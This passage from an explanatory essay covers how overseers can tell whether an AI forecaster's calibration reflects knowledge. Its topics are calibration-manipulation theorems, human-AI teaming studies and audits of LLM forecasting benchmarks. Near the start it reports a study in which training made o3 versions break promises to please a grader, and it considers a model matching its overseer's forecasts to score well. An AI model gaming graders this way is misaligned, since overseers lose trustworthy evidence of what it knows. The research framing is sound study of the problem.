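The problem is worse if developers use such scores in training. Each move from 60% toward the manager's 10% would improve the model's score, even if it made the forecast less accurate. Once training had closed the gap, she couldn't tell whether the model shared her view of antibiotics or had only learned what that view was.

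*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence that training can teach a model to favor what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims only for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. To distinguish the two motives, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

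The copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. What the copies read about the grader thus changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The tendency to follow the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

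These models had no safety training, and they were writing code, not making forecasts. Still, if a grader compared a model's probabilities with an overseer's, a model that has learned to give graders what they want could easily do well by matching the overseer's. Researchers could test for this with the same method. They could teach one copy of a forecasting model that its grader thinks drug shortages are common and another that its grader thinks they are rare, then ask both about the same drugs. If the two copies gave different forecasts, the manager would have good reason to ignore the model's agreement with her.

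### What people do with a model's answer

So far the manager has held firmly to her 10%, but real overseers may change their estimates too readily. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 hard two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants stated their own probability, read an answer from GPT-4, revised their probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online and revised it again. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy on these questions was 75%.

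The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. That group finished with 73% of the questions right, and the other group with 74%. Someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer. Finding nothing can justify more confidence, but how much depends on how likely the research was to expose a mistake. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure of an answer, and her research would expose half of all wrong answers and never count against a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become 86% sure. If her research would expose only a tenth of wrong answers, she should become 77% sure. Before she begins, she should expect the research to leave her confidence unchanged on average,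 since it could either raise or lower it. The participants' confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike, so they must have begun with too little confidence or ended with too much.

They weren't experts in these fields, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A pharmacist checking a claim about antibiotics might do better. But the result suggests that the manager should write down her own probability before she looks at the model's. If she forms it afterwards, their agreement may show only that the model persuaded her.

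Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an overseer who sensibly weighs their own probability and the model's can still make poor decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. They assume that a rational person who would act on a given pair of probabilities would also act if both were higher. Suppose the manager and the model each answer either 40% or 60%, and each of the four combinations covers 100 drugs.

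- When both say 40%, 50 of the 100 drugs run short.
- When one says 40% and the other 60%, 30 of the 100 run short, whichever of them gave the higher number.
- When both say 60%, 90 of the 100 run short.

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 drugs to which the model gave 40%, 80 run short, and of the 200 to which it gave 60%, 120 do. The same is true of the manager. But among the drugs to which she gave 40%, a higher number from the model is a sign of lower risk. If extra stock is worth buying whenever the risk is above 40%, she should buy it when both give 40% and refrain when only one gives 60%. Hardly anyone would think of doing that, and it breaks the rule that higher numbers should make her more willing to buy.

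As a remedy, they propose calibrating the model separately within each level of the human's own confidence. This resembles the first round of conversation calibration, and it too requires data on past outcomes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 judgements by 471 people, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes with help from a classifier. On the city task, the classifier's confidence almost always rose and fell with the true rate, whatever people had thought beforehand. It was also the only task where people with the classifier's help did better than the classifier alone. Measured by the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, assisted people scored 84.7% on the city task against the classifier's 84.4%, and 82.0% against 86.7% on the paintings. These results fit the theory, but they compare only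 four tasks, and the difference on the city task is very small. The researchers say an experiment would have to show that realigning a classifier improves decisions on a given task.

A model can also help an overseer by signalling when its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose she gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. One model gets 80% right but is equally confident every time, so her best policy is always to follow it and score 80%. A second model gets only 75% right, but it is right 95% of the time on the half of the questions where it is confident and 55% on the other half. If she follows it on the first half and trusts herself on the second, she will average 82.5%, assuming she does equally well on both halves. The second model is more useful to her, despite being less accurate, because its confidence helps her decide when to rely on her own judgement. Ranking the models by accuracy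 alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive the general conditions for such reversals and confirm the effect in an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation.

### What only the overseer knows

The best reason to keep the overseer's beliefs in the check is that she may have information the model lacks. The manager may have spoken to a wholesaler that morning. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years. It compares two ways of using such knowledge: combining the human's and the model's predictions, and having an automatic rule decide each time which of them should predict.

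An automatic rule can choose badly because it uses only the information the model has. Suppose the manager has spoken to the wholesaler about a third of the drugs. Her predictions are right 95% of the time for those drugs and 55% of the time for the others, while the model is right 70% of the time for both. The rule has no data on her conversations, so it can only compare averages. The manager's average is about 68%, so the rule always picks the model and is right 70% of the time. If the manager predicted the drugs she has asked about and the model predicted the rest, they would be right about 78% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when the missing information changes who the better predictor is, no such rule can in general make up this kind of loss, however well it is calibrated.

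Combining predictions uses the overseer's information, but loses some of it if she gives only a verdict, such as "shortage", without saying how sure she is. The greater danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she and the model start from the same odds of 1 to 27, and both read the letter that triples them. Each arrives at 1 to 9, or 10%. A formula that treats their evidence as independent would triple the odds twice for the same letter and arrive at 1 to 3, or 25%.

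Nalisnick and colleagues saw the effect of shared evidence when they combined an image classifier's predictions about photographs of skin lesions with those of simulated humans, which were also classifiers. When the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the combined prediction was most accurate with the best-calibrated image classifier. But the worst-calibrated image classifier gave the most accurate combined prediction when the simulated human looked at the same photograph using the same kind of classifier. Improving one forecaster's calibration can therefore make the pair less accurate if both rely on the same evidence.

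The manager can do something the automatic rule can't, because she knows which wholesalers she has spoken to. People may already work this way. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people with a language model's help beat both unaided people and the model alone. On questions of fact, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who didn't (4.5 against 5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This is a good way to use private information, but it doesn't involve checking the model, and as models improve it will mean deferring almost every time.

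### Using disagreement to choose what to investigate

The manager can also use her own beliefs to decide where to look more closely. If she has forecasts for 500 drugs and time to investigate 50, she can rank the drugs in a few minutes by the gap between the model's forecasts and hers. The expected loss from being wrong grows with the square of the gap, so a gap of 50 points matters a hundred times as much as a gap of 5. She doesn't have to assume her prior is better, because either forecast may turn out to be the mistaken one.

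She can then try to find out where a gap comes from. If the model has mentioned a factory fire that she hadn't heard about, she can ask for its forecast assuming the fire never happened. If the answer falls to near her 10%, the disagreement was about evidence, and a phone call to the factory may settle it. If the answer stays near 60%, the fire had little to do with it, and she should look at the model's assumptions, perhaps by asking it to estimate how many comparable drugs run short in a normal year. Changing the facts is safer than asking the model for its reasons. In the experiment with the crime stories, swapping the suspects revealed the bias that the models' explanations had hidden.

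Disagreement is useful in this way only if the model still disagrees when it has grounds to. Oktar and colleagues argue that developers should train models to express where they diverge from human judgement, because people can't detect misalignment otherwise. If a developer rewarded the model for matching its overseers, the list of wide gaps would shrink, and the manager would have less information for deciding which of the 500 forecasts to look into.

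She should also check some forecasts where she and the model agree, since both can be wrong together, as human and AI forecasters were about the Millennium Problem. A random sample is enough to catch a common fault. If one in ten of the agreed forecasts contained a serious mistake, a random sample of thirty would include at least one such forecast about 96% of the time. She would still have to recognise the mistake, which may be difficult if she has made it herself.

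## Whether a forecaster can pass without knowledge

Outcomes can expose a mistake that the manager and the model share. But even if years of the model's daily forecasts turn out to be well calibrated, that doesn't show that the model knows anything about drug supply. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be just as well calibrated by always giving it, and in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate.

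### Calibrated on every sequence

Their theorem concerns a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day, learns whether it rained, and may choose forecasts partly at random. Some such method brings the calibration error arbitrarily close to zero, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. That probability comes only from the forecaster's random choices. The result holds even if an opponent picks each day's weather after studying all the earlier forecasts, as long as the opponent can't see that day's random choice.

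The forecaster has to randomise. If the forecaster used a fixed rule, the opponent could make it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50% or more and wet whenever it was less, and the forecasts would be badly calibrated.

Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a simple method for a forecaster who can say only 25% or 75%. With only two possible forecasts, the standard is loose. It must rain on at least half of the "75%" days and on at most half of the "25%" days. The forecaster can keep two tallies, both starting at zero.

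- H goes up by 1 when a "75%" day is dry and down by 1 when it is wet.
- L goes up by 1 when a "25%" day is wet and down by 1 when it is dry.

If H is zero or less, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if L is zero or less, the forecaster says 25%. If both are positive, the forecaster chooses at random, saying 25% with probability H ÷ (H + L). Here are six days against an opponent who knows the method:

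| Day | H, L before | Forecast | Weather | H, L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 75% | dry | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 25% | wet | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 75% (random) | wet | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 75% | dry | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 25% (random) | dry | 1, 0 |
| 6 | 1, 0 | 25% | wet | 1, 1 |

On days 1, 2, 4 and 6 the opponent can predict the forecast and make it miss, but this only raises a tally from 0 to 1. On days 3 and 5 the opponent has to guess the forecast, and the odds of the random choice make H² + L² rise by 1 on average whether it rains or not. If negative tallies count as zero, the sum never rises by more than 1 a day on average, so after 10,000 days it averages at most 10,000 and each tally averages at most 100. If half of those days were "75%" days, an H of 100 would mean that it rained on 49% of them, one percentage point short of the standard. After a million days the shortfall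 would be about a tenth of a percentage point.

This forecaster has learned nothing about weather and has only chosen forecasts that offset earlier errors in its calibration record. Similar methods work however finely the probability scale is divided.

Foster and Vohra's survey proves the theorem by treating forecasting as a game in which the opponent picks the sequence and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. If the opponent had to announce in advance the lottery that picks the sequence, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted forecast, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves in such a game doesn't matter. Since the forecaster can keep the error small against every announced lottery, some single randomised method keeps it small against every sequence without an announcement.

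### Harder tests

Checking selected days separately doesn't solve this. Foster and Vohra report that a single forecasting method can pass every checking rule a computer could run, on every sequence of outcomes.

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that ignorant forecasters can pass many tests besides calibration. Suppose a test reaches a verdict by some deadline and very probably passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant forecaster can then pass it with the same high probability. The proof relies on the fact that a lottery over random processes is itself a random process. If some lottery defeated every ignorant forecaster, a forecaster could announce that lottery's probabilities. Those would be the true ones, so the test would very probably pass that forecaster. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among such tests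 is another test of the same kind.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, considered all tests that use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made, without requiring a verdict by a fixed date. If a truthful expert passes such a test with probability 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε, however much data the tester collects. Their simplest example is a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The ignorant forecaster says 100% when the average forecast is too low, 0% when it is too high, and 50% when it is exactly right.

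*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to tests whose verdict may depend on the whole infinite sequence. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test that a true expert always passes, provided the test belongs to the Borel class, which includes every test a person could carry out. Exceptions exist outside that class if one accepts the axiom of choice, but they have no practical use.

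### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

One solution is to ask the forecaster for a complete theory at the start, including predictions after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Pomatto's slides give a simple test of this kind about white and black swans, which also works for drug shortages.

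Under any theory, the probability of the story "no shortage for n winters, then a shortage at some later date" shrinks to zero as n grows. The tester finds an n at which the forecaster's theory gives this story a probability below 5%, and fails the forecaster only if the story comes true. An expert with the true theory therefore fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can draw a theory at random, but for some number N, 99% of draws lead to an n of N or less. If N winters pass without a shortage and one comes later, that forecaster fails with probability 99%. To choose n, the tester has to know in advance what the theory predicts after n winters without a shortage, and a record of daily forecasts does not contain that.

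Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that an ignorant forecaster can put off failure for any number of periods chosen in advance, on any test that rarely rejects the truth. If the manager is expected to retire in thirty years, for example, the forecaster can plan to last for forty. This is because the earlier impossibility result applies to any test that stops at a fixed date.

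Another way to stop ignorant forecasters from passing is to limit their computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its possible factors. A forecaster without knowledge could pass only by factoring such numbers, and no efficient general method for doing so is publicly known. The impossibility theorems imply that a successful ignorant strategy exists, but carrying it out may take far more computation than running the test. Many overseers of large language models apply simple tests to vastly more complicated forecasters, and Foster and Vohra conclude that an overseer should be sceptical when such a forecaster passes.

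*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a third approach, *cross-calibration*, which groups cases by the combination of forecasts they received. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% on days when another says 30%, the frequency on those days can't match both, so at least one of them must fail. The manager's table of 340 drugs grouped cases in the same way. If its pattern continued over a long record, both she and the model would fail, because 45% of the drugs for which one said 10% and the other said 60% ran short.

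A true expert passes cross-calibration with probability 1 whatever the other forecasters do. If a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes, though the processes in that set are not necessarily unlikely. Without a true expert, a stricter version of the test guarantees only that no two ignorant forecasters can both pass, except on a small set of sequences. One of them still might pass, and some true experts fail the stricter version.

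The result also assumes that ignorant forecasters can't coordinate their random choices. If they could, they would act as one forecaster and pass together. The assumption is reasonable for two rival consultants but much less safe for two copies of one model, which could make the same "random" choices without communicating. Their agreement would then add little evidence of knowledge.

### What the tester has to assume

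Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, lets the tester have a prior of her own. She updates it as outcomes arrive and makes her own forecasts. The expert passes if two conditions hold:

1. In the long run, the expert's forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than hers did.
2. The expert's forecasts kept differing from hers, so that the sum of the squared differences grows without limit.

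Suppose the manager gives each of ten drugs a 10% chance of running short and the model gives each 60%. Each shortage multiplies the ratio of the model's likelihood to the manager's by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, and each drug that stays in stock multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. If one drug runs short, the manager's likelihood is about 246 times the model's, but if six do, the model's is about 1,800 times hers. The model's likelihood is higher only if at least four drugs run short.

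The average multiplier under the manager's own probabilities is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 1, and it is the same whatever the model forecasts. So she doesn't expect a forecaster without knowledge to gain on average. The second condition stops such a forecaster from passing by gambling until the ratio happens to exceed 1 and then copying her forecasts forever. Stewart proves that a forecaster without knowledge fails with probability 1 under the manager's prior, even if the forecaster knows that prior. A true expert fails only if the manager's own forecasts approach the truth quickly, and then an expert would have added little.

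*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) replaces the tester's personal prior with a limit on which processes the tester regards as possible. Some limit is necessary. Suppose a forecaster passes simply by beating a fixed benchmark over ten winters with two possible outcomes each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. An ignorant forecaster can pick one history at random, give it probability zero, and scale up the benchmark's probabilities for the rest. The forecaster then beats the benchmark unless that history occurs, and so passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

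The trick fails if, for example, everyone agrees that each drug runs short independently at one fixed but unknown rate, and the forecaster has to name that rate in advance. The tester compares the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely. Suppose 350 of 1,000 drugs run short. A forecaster who named 35% beats the Bayesian by about 26 to 1, because the Bayesian had to learn the rate from the data. One who named 40% loses by more than 7 to 1. A forecaster who picked a rate at random would have about an 8% chance of passing, and more data would lower that chance.

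Pomatto's general result is that a test can separate experts from ignorant forecasters if and only if some prior over the allowed processes produces average forecasts very far from every one of those processes. This condition fails if the tester also allows the rate to be drawn at random, because the imaginary Bayesian's forecasts then become a permitted theory. An ignorant forecaster can announce them, and any test that passes forecasters who announce the true process must pass this one too. The condition also fails if the tester allows only processes close to one reference process. The forecaster can then announce the reference process, and no amount of data will reliably show whether the true process is instead one of those close to it.

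A restriction on the allowed processes can also be wrong. If one factory closure causes shortages of many drugs, an expert who knows this will fail a test that assumes shortages are independent. Allowing more processes reduces that risk, but the 2019 version of Pomatto's *Testable Forecasts* points out that doing so also weakens the guarantee. An ignorant forecaster is only sure to fail under at least one allowed process, and in a large set that process may be implausible.

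Both approaches make the check depend again on part of the overseer's prior. Under Pomatto's approach, the overseer and the forecaster must agree about which processes are possible, but they can disagree about how likely each one is. The theorem on merging required a similar agreement. Agreeing on much more than this would defeat the test, as happens when everyone accepts nearly the same reference process.

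Stewart's test doesn't require the forecaster to accept any of the manager's prior. A model that shared all of her prior and evidence would fail because its forecasts would never differ from hers. Her prior still matters because the test's protection against ignorant forecasters holds only under that prior. Suppose she is certain that no more than 15% of drugs run short, but in fact 35% do. However much she updates, her forecasts will stay at or below 15%, and a forecaster who picked 30% at random will beat her.

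Calibration is also useful because it is a weak condition. Foster and Vohra suggest that economists might replace the common prior assumption with the assumption that people's beliefs are calibrated. People with any priors could meet that condition, since a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. The conversation protocol of Collina and colleagues uses this fact, but agreement reached that way does not prove that either party knows much about the subject.

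### Beating a rival's forecasts

A simpler remedy is to stop using calibration alone as a test of knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend the Brier score, which also rewards a forecaster for separating cases that tend to turn out differently. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can predict rain after one wet day and dry weather after two, and be right about 90% of the time in each case. An ignorant forecaster can correct the probabilities given to groups of days but has no way to find groups like these.

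The two-tally method does badly on this measure. If rain is like a fair coin toss, forecasts of 25% and 75% earn an average Brier score of 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

Foster and Hart then ask whether someone can improve an expert's calibration without losing the expert's knowledge. Their method, which they call *calibeating*, replaces each of the expert's forecasts with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the expert gave that same forecast. If the expert gave five drugs an 80% chance of running short and three did, the method forecasts 60% the next time the expert forecasts 80%. For any sequence of outcomes, the method's Brier score is better than the expert's in the long run by at least the expert's calibration error.

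A better Brier score than an expert's doesn't prove knowledge if the forecaster could see the expert's forecasts. Calibeating groups events by the expert's forecast and replaces that forecast with how often past events in the group happened. The same could happen on ForecastBench, which shows participants the market price. A system that learned how often events priced at 80% happened could beat the market slightly without understanding any of the questions. To find out what a model itself knows, an overseer should hide other people's forecasts from it, or at least give it credit only for what it adds to them.

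In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025, revised June 2026) ask whether these results depend on the Brier score. A scoring rule is *proper* if honest forecasts earn the best expected score, and every decision that depends on a forecast creates such a rule. They prove that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. Calibeating doesn't carry over in the same way, because one forecaster can beat another's Brier score as required and still fall short under a different rule, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

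This matters to the manager because she buys extra stock only above some threshold. Her loss jumps when a forecast crosses the threshold, and the guarantee for the simple replacement method covers only rules without such jumps. A more elaborate method works for all bounded proper rules. It uses randomisation and sorts the cases by both its own forecasts and the expert's.

According to the same paper, a manager who always acts on a calibrated model's forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning she could not have done better by treating all the "60%" forecasts as some other number. This holds even if the model is ignorant. Its forecasts would not help her choose between drugs, but acting on them would do her no systematic harm, as long as outcomes keep arriving and the model keeps adjusting to them.

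### A model trained on outcomes

The theorems show what a forecaster could do if they wanted to pass and adjusted to each result. Whether a trained model does anything similar depends largely on the feedback it gets.

Suppose a model with fixed weights answers 1,000 questions before anyone tells it any of the outcomes. Its answers will be the same whether all 1,000 events happen or none do. Calibration would require answers close to 100% in the first case and close to 0% in the second. So no method, even a random one, is calibrated on every set of outcomes in this setting, and the 1998 theorem doesn't apply. Barring luck, a good record on such questions shows that the model has learned at least roughly how often these kinds of events happen.

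Good discrimination under these conditions is stronger evidence of knowledge. Suppose ten of twenty drugs will run short, and a forecaster randomly picks ten as the most likely to do so. The chance that at least eight picks are right is about 1.2%. If the model did that well without seeing anyone else's forecasts, it would be hard to argue that it knew nothing relevant to drug supply.

The theorems come closer to applying when a forecasting system can read a file of its past forecasts and their outcomes, or when its developer retrains it every month on the latest results. If the developer rewarded calibration alone, training could favour any habit that offsets past miscalibration, even if the system had no intent to deceive. Rewarding the Brier score makes this less likely, since random adjustments make forecasts less accurate. A developer may also rescale a model's probabilities to fit past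 outcomes. This rescaling alone can produce good calibration, in which case the overseer has to look at discrimination to learn what the model contributed.

If a model's weights are fixed, an overseer can also give it invented histories and ask what it would predict after each one, which she could hardly do with a human expert. The tests of complete theories require this kind of information, and she can get it without waiting years for real outcomes. The model's answers may not fit together as one coherent theory, in which case those tests would not apply as they stand, but a simpler experiment would still be informative. She could show the model the same drugs with two invented track records, one in which its forecasts had been too high and one in which they had been too low. Then she could keep the track record fixed and change the facts about the factories. If the forecasts moved a great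 deal with the track record and hardly at all with the factories, she would have good reason to think that the model was calibrated only because it kept correcting for its past errors.

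## What audits of language models on resolved questions have found

In most published audits, a model with fixed weights answers a list of questions without feedback, so its record is some evidence of what it learned in training. The strength of that evidence depends on how the auditor chose the questions and how many there were.

### How an audit works

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) is a typical audit. Nel collected 1,531 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, keeping at most two from any recurring series. To keep the five models from recalling outcomes, Nel kept only questions that closed after October 1, 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs, and drew 300 of them at random. All 300 resolved within 46 days, 40% of them to "yes".

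Each model read the question and the rules for settling it, answered yes or no, and gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". Nel sorted these numbers into ten groups by size and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all forecasts in the group) × |average forecast − share that happened|.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made 34 forecasts between 50% and 60%. They averaged 56.6%, but only 35.3% of the events happened, so this group adds 34/300 × 0.213, or 0.024, to the ECE. The ten groups add up to 0.120, an average gap of 12 percentage points. The calibration term in Murphy's split averages squared gaps, so it gives much smaller numbers. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.012 for a Claude Opus model has a square root of 0.11, which is close to 0.120. From here on, "calibration error" means ECE.

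The auditor then needs a baseline for the model. Always forecasting the base rate of 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, which is better by less than one standard error on 300 questions, so the difference could easily be luck.

GPT-5.2 had the worst calibration error of the five, 0.395, but that figure is almost certainly too high. It gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", it was predicting "yes" nearly every time and would have been right about 40% of the time, yet 65% of its answers were right. It must often have answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that "no", which the scoring counted as confidence in "yes". The results for the other three models, 0.284 to 0.298, show signs of the same mix-up.

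GPT-5.2 was still overconfident. Its confidence in its answers averaged 80%, and 28% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence were wrong. But Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse rests largely on the inflated figure and on comparing models from different companies. All five models are about a year old, and newer ones have replaced them.

### What the number of questions allows

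Suppose an auditor collects 100 claims to which a model gave 90%, and 80% is the true rate. The standard error of the observed share is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04,

so the ten-point gap is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence. To see a five-point gap equally clearly, the auditor would need about 320 claims.

Small probabilities are harder to check. If a model assigns 1% to events that happen 3% of the time, the auditor should expect 3 events in 100 cases, where the model's forecasts imply 1. But even if 1% is right, three or more events will occur about 8% of the time, and if 3% is right, one or no events will occur about 19% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the auditor should expect 30 events rather than 10, and chance will hardly ever produce a difference that large. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% as clearly would take 10,000 cases.

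These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry only as much information as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions count as about 9. The standard error in the first example grows from 4 points to 13, and the ten-point gap is no longer evidence of much. Collecting more questions of the same sort hardly helps, because 1,000 of them count as 9.9 and no number counts as more than 10.

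Real lists are rarely that bad. If the 100 questions fall into twenty groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups, they carry about as much information as 71 independent questions. But Nel's 300 questions all closed within the same seven weeks, and one piece of political or financial news could have settled several of them.

Random gaps between forecasts and outcomes also count as calibration error, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with thirty forecasts in each of ten groups would show an error of about 0.06. Some of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.120 is therefore probably chance. Chance probably doesn't explain its overconfidence in forecasts above 90%. It made 20 of these, averaging 94.6%, and only 14 of the events happened. If those probabilities had been correct and the events independent, the chance of six or more misses would have been about 1 in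 2,000.

### Leaked answers and selective question sets

A model that has already seen the answers will look knowledgeable and well calibrated. Checking its training cutoff only partly guards against this, because published cutoffs are often estimates and later training can add newer facts.

Search tools are a bigger source of leaked answers. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave models up to ten news excerpts per question and set the search engine to return nothing published after the question was written. Later articles came through anyway, including some that practically gave the answer, and the researchers had to remove them. They cite Paleka and colleagues (2025), who warn about this kind of unreliable news retrieval, relying too heavily on training dates, and "logical leakage", where the way a question set was put together reveals the answers.

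Suppose an auditor in 2026 collects resolved questions, and one asks whether a manufacturer will stop making an antibiotic before 2030. The question resolves "yes" as soon as the manufacturer stops, but it can't resolve "no" until 2030, so every question of this form in the auditor's collection has the answer "yes". A model could exploit this pattern without knowing anything about antibiotics, and an honest forecaster who gave such events 10% would look badly miscalibrated.

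*AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum review, casts doubt on several papers that claim to match superforecasters on already-resolved questions, mainly because many of them report information leaks. Levy's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025) prevented one kind of leak by letting models read Wikipedia articles only as they stood on a chosen date. The surest way to prevent leaks is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answer, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do.

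Live tests also have a selection problem, because short-term questions resolve first. Good Judgment made this complaint in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* in April 2026, adding that the resolved questions also tended to be ones that ForecastBench generates automatically from data series. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider their outcomes nearly certain.

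Researchers also discard questions on purpose. Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions and kept 392, dropping items such as a "daily coinflip". In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) excluded questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency, which they considered hard to model. Both choices are sensible, but an overseer can't assume the results hold for the excluded kinds of question.

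### The best systems against people and markets

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, but by July 2026 it was reporting that several systems probably had. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The institute put this figure at around 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Dominus's August figures for market questions were 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

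The human score in that comparison is based on little data. It comes from one set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the objection is fair, and the institute says its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

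Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price that participants could see, and 442 were significantly worse. After allowing for the number of tests, none of the entries, including the superforecasters', was significantly better.

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots can't copy them. Its head-to-head score is zero when the two teams do equally well and negative when the professionals do better.

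| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring result, based on 99 shared questions, has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus found that the professionals scored better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots scored better, it was often by a larger margin. The bot team combines the ten best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

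All of these contests measure overall accuracy, so they don't show which side is better calibrated. They also test whole forecasting systems rather than language models alone. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts, correct their calibration afterwards and cap extreme probabilities. A supply manager who types her question into a chatbot gets none of these adjustments. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

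### Differences between topics

Karkar and Chopra asked four models 25 questions on each of six topics. Without news, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, where always saying 50% would have scored better. Its calibration error was 0.09 on geopolitics and 0.26 on sports.

Twenty-five questions per topic is too few to measure those gaps precisely. If a forecaster says 80% each time and is right 80% of the time, the squared error is 0.04 on four questions out of five and 0.64 on the fifth, so a 25-question average has a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between two topics then has a standard error of about 0.07. The 0.14 gap is only twice that, and it is the largest of fifteen possible comparisons between topics. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made five forecasts each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would show a calibration error of about 0.15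 on average. The study gives decent reason to suspect that topics differ, but doesn't establish by how much.

Some of its numbers also seem to have the same fault as Nel's. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes" that matched its answers, the squared error would be at most 0.25 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the average could not exceed 0.34.

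Adding news improved forecasts on some topics and worsened them on others. GPT-5 improved from 0.21 to 0.18 on politics and from 0.28 to 0.23 on sports, but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 on entertainment. In one case, a model was asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, it took MATS for an academic programme that usually opens applications then, and correctly said yes. When given news excerpts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it switched to no. Another model abandoned a correct forecast about tariffs on China after reading headlines that called an increase likely.

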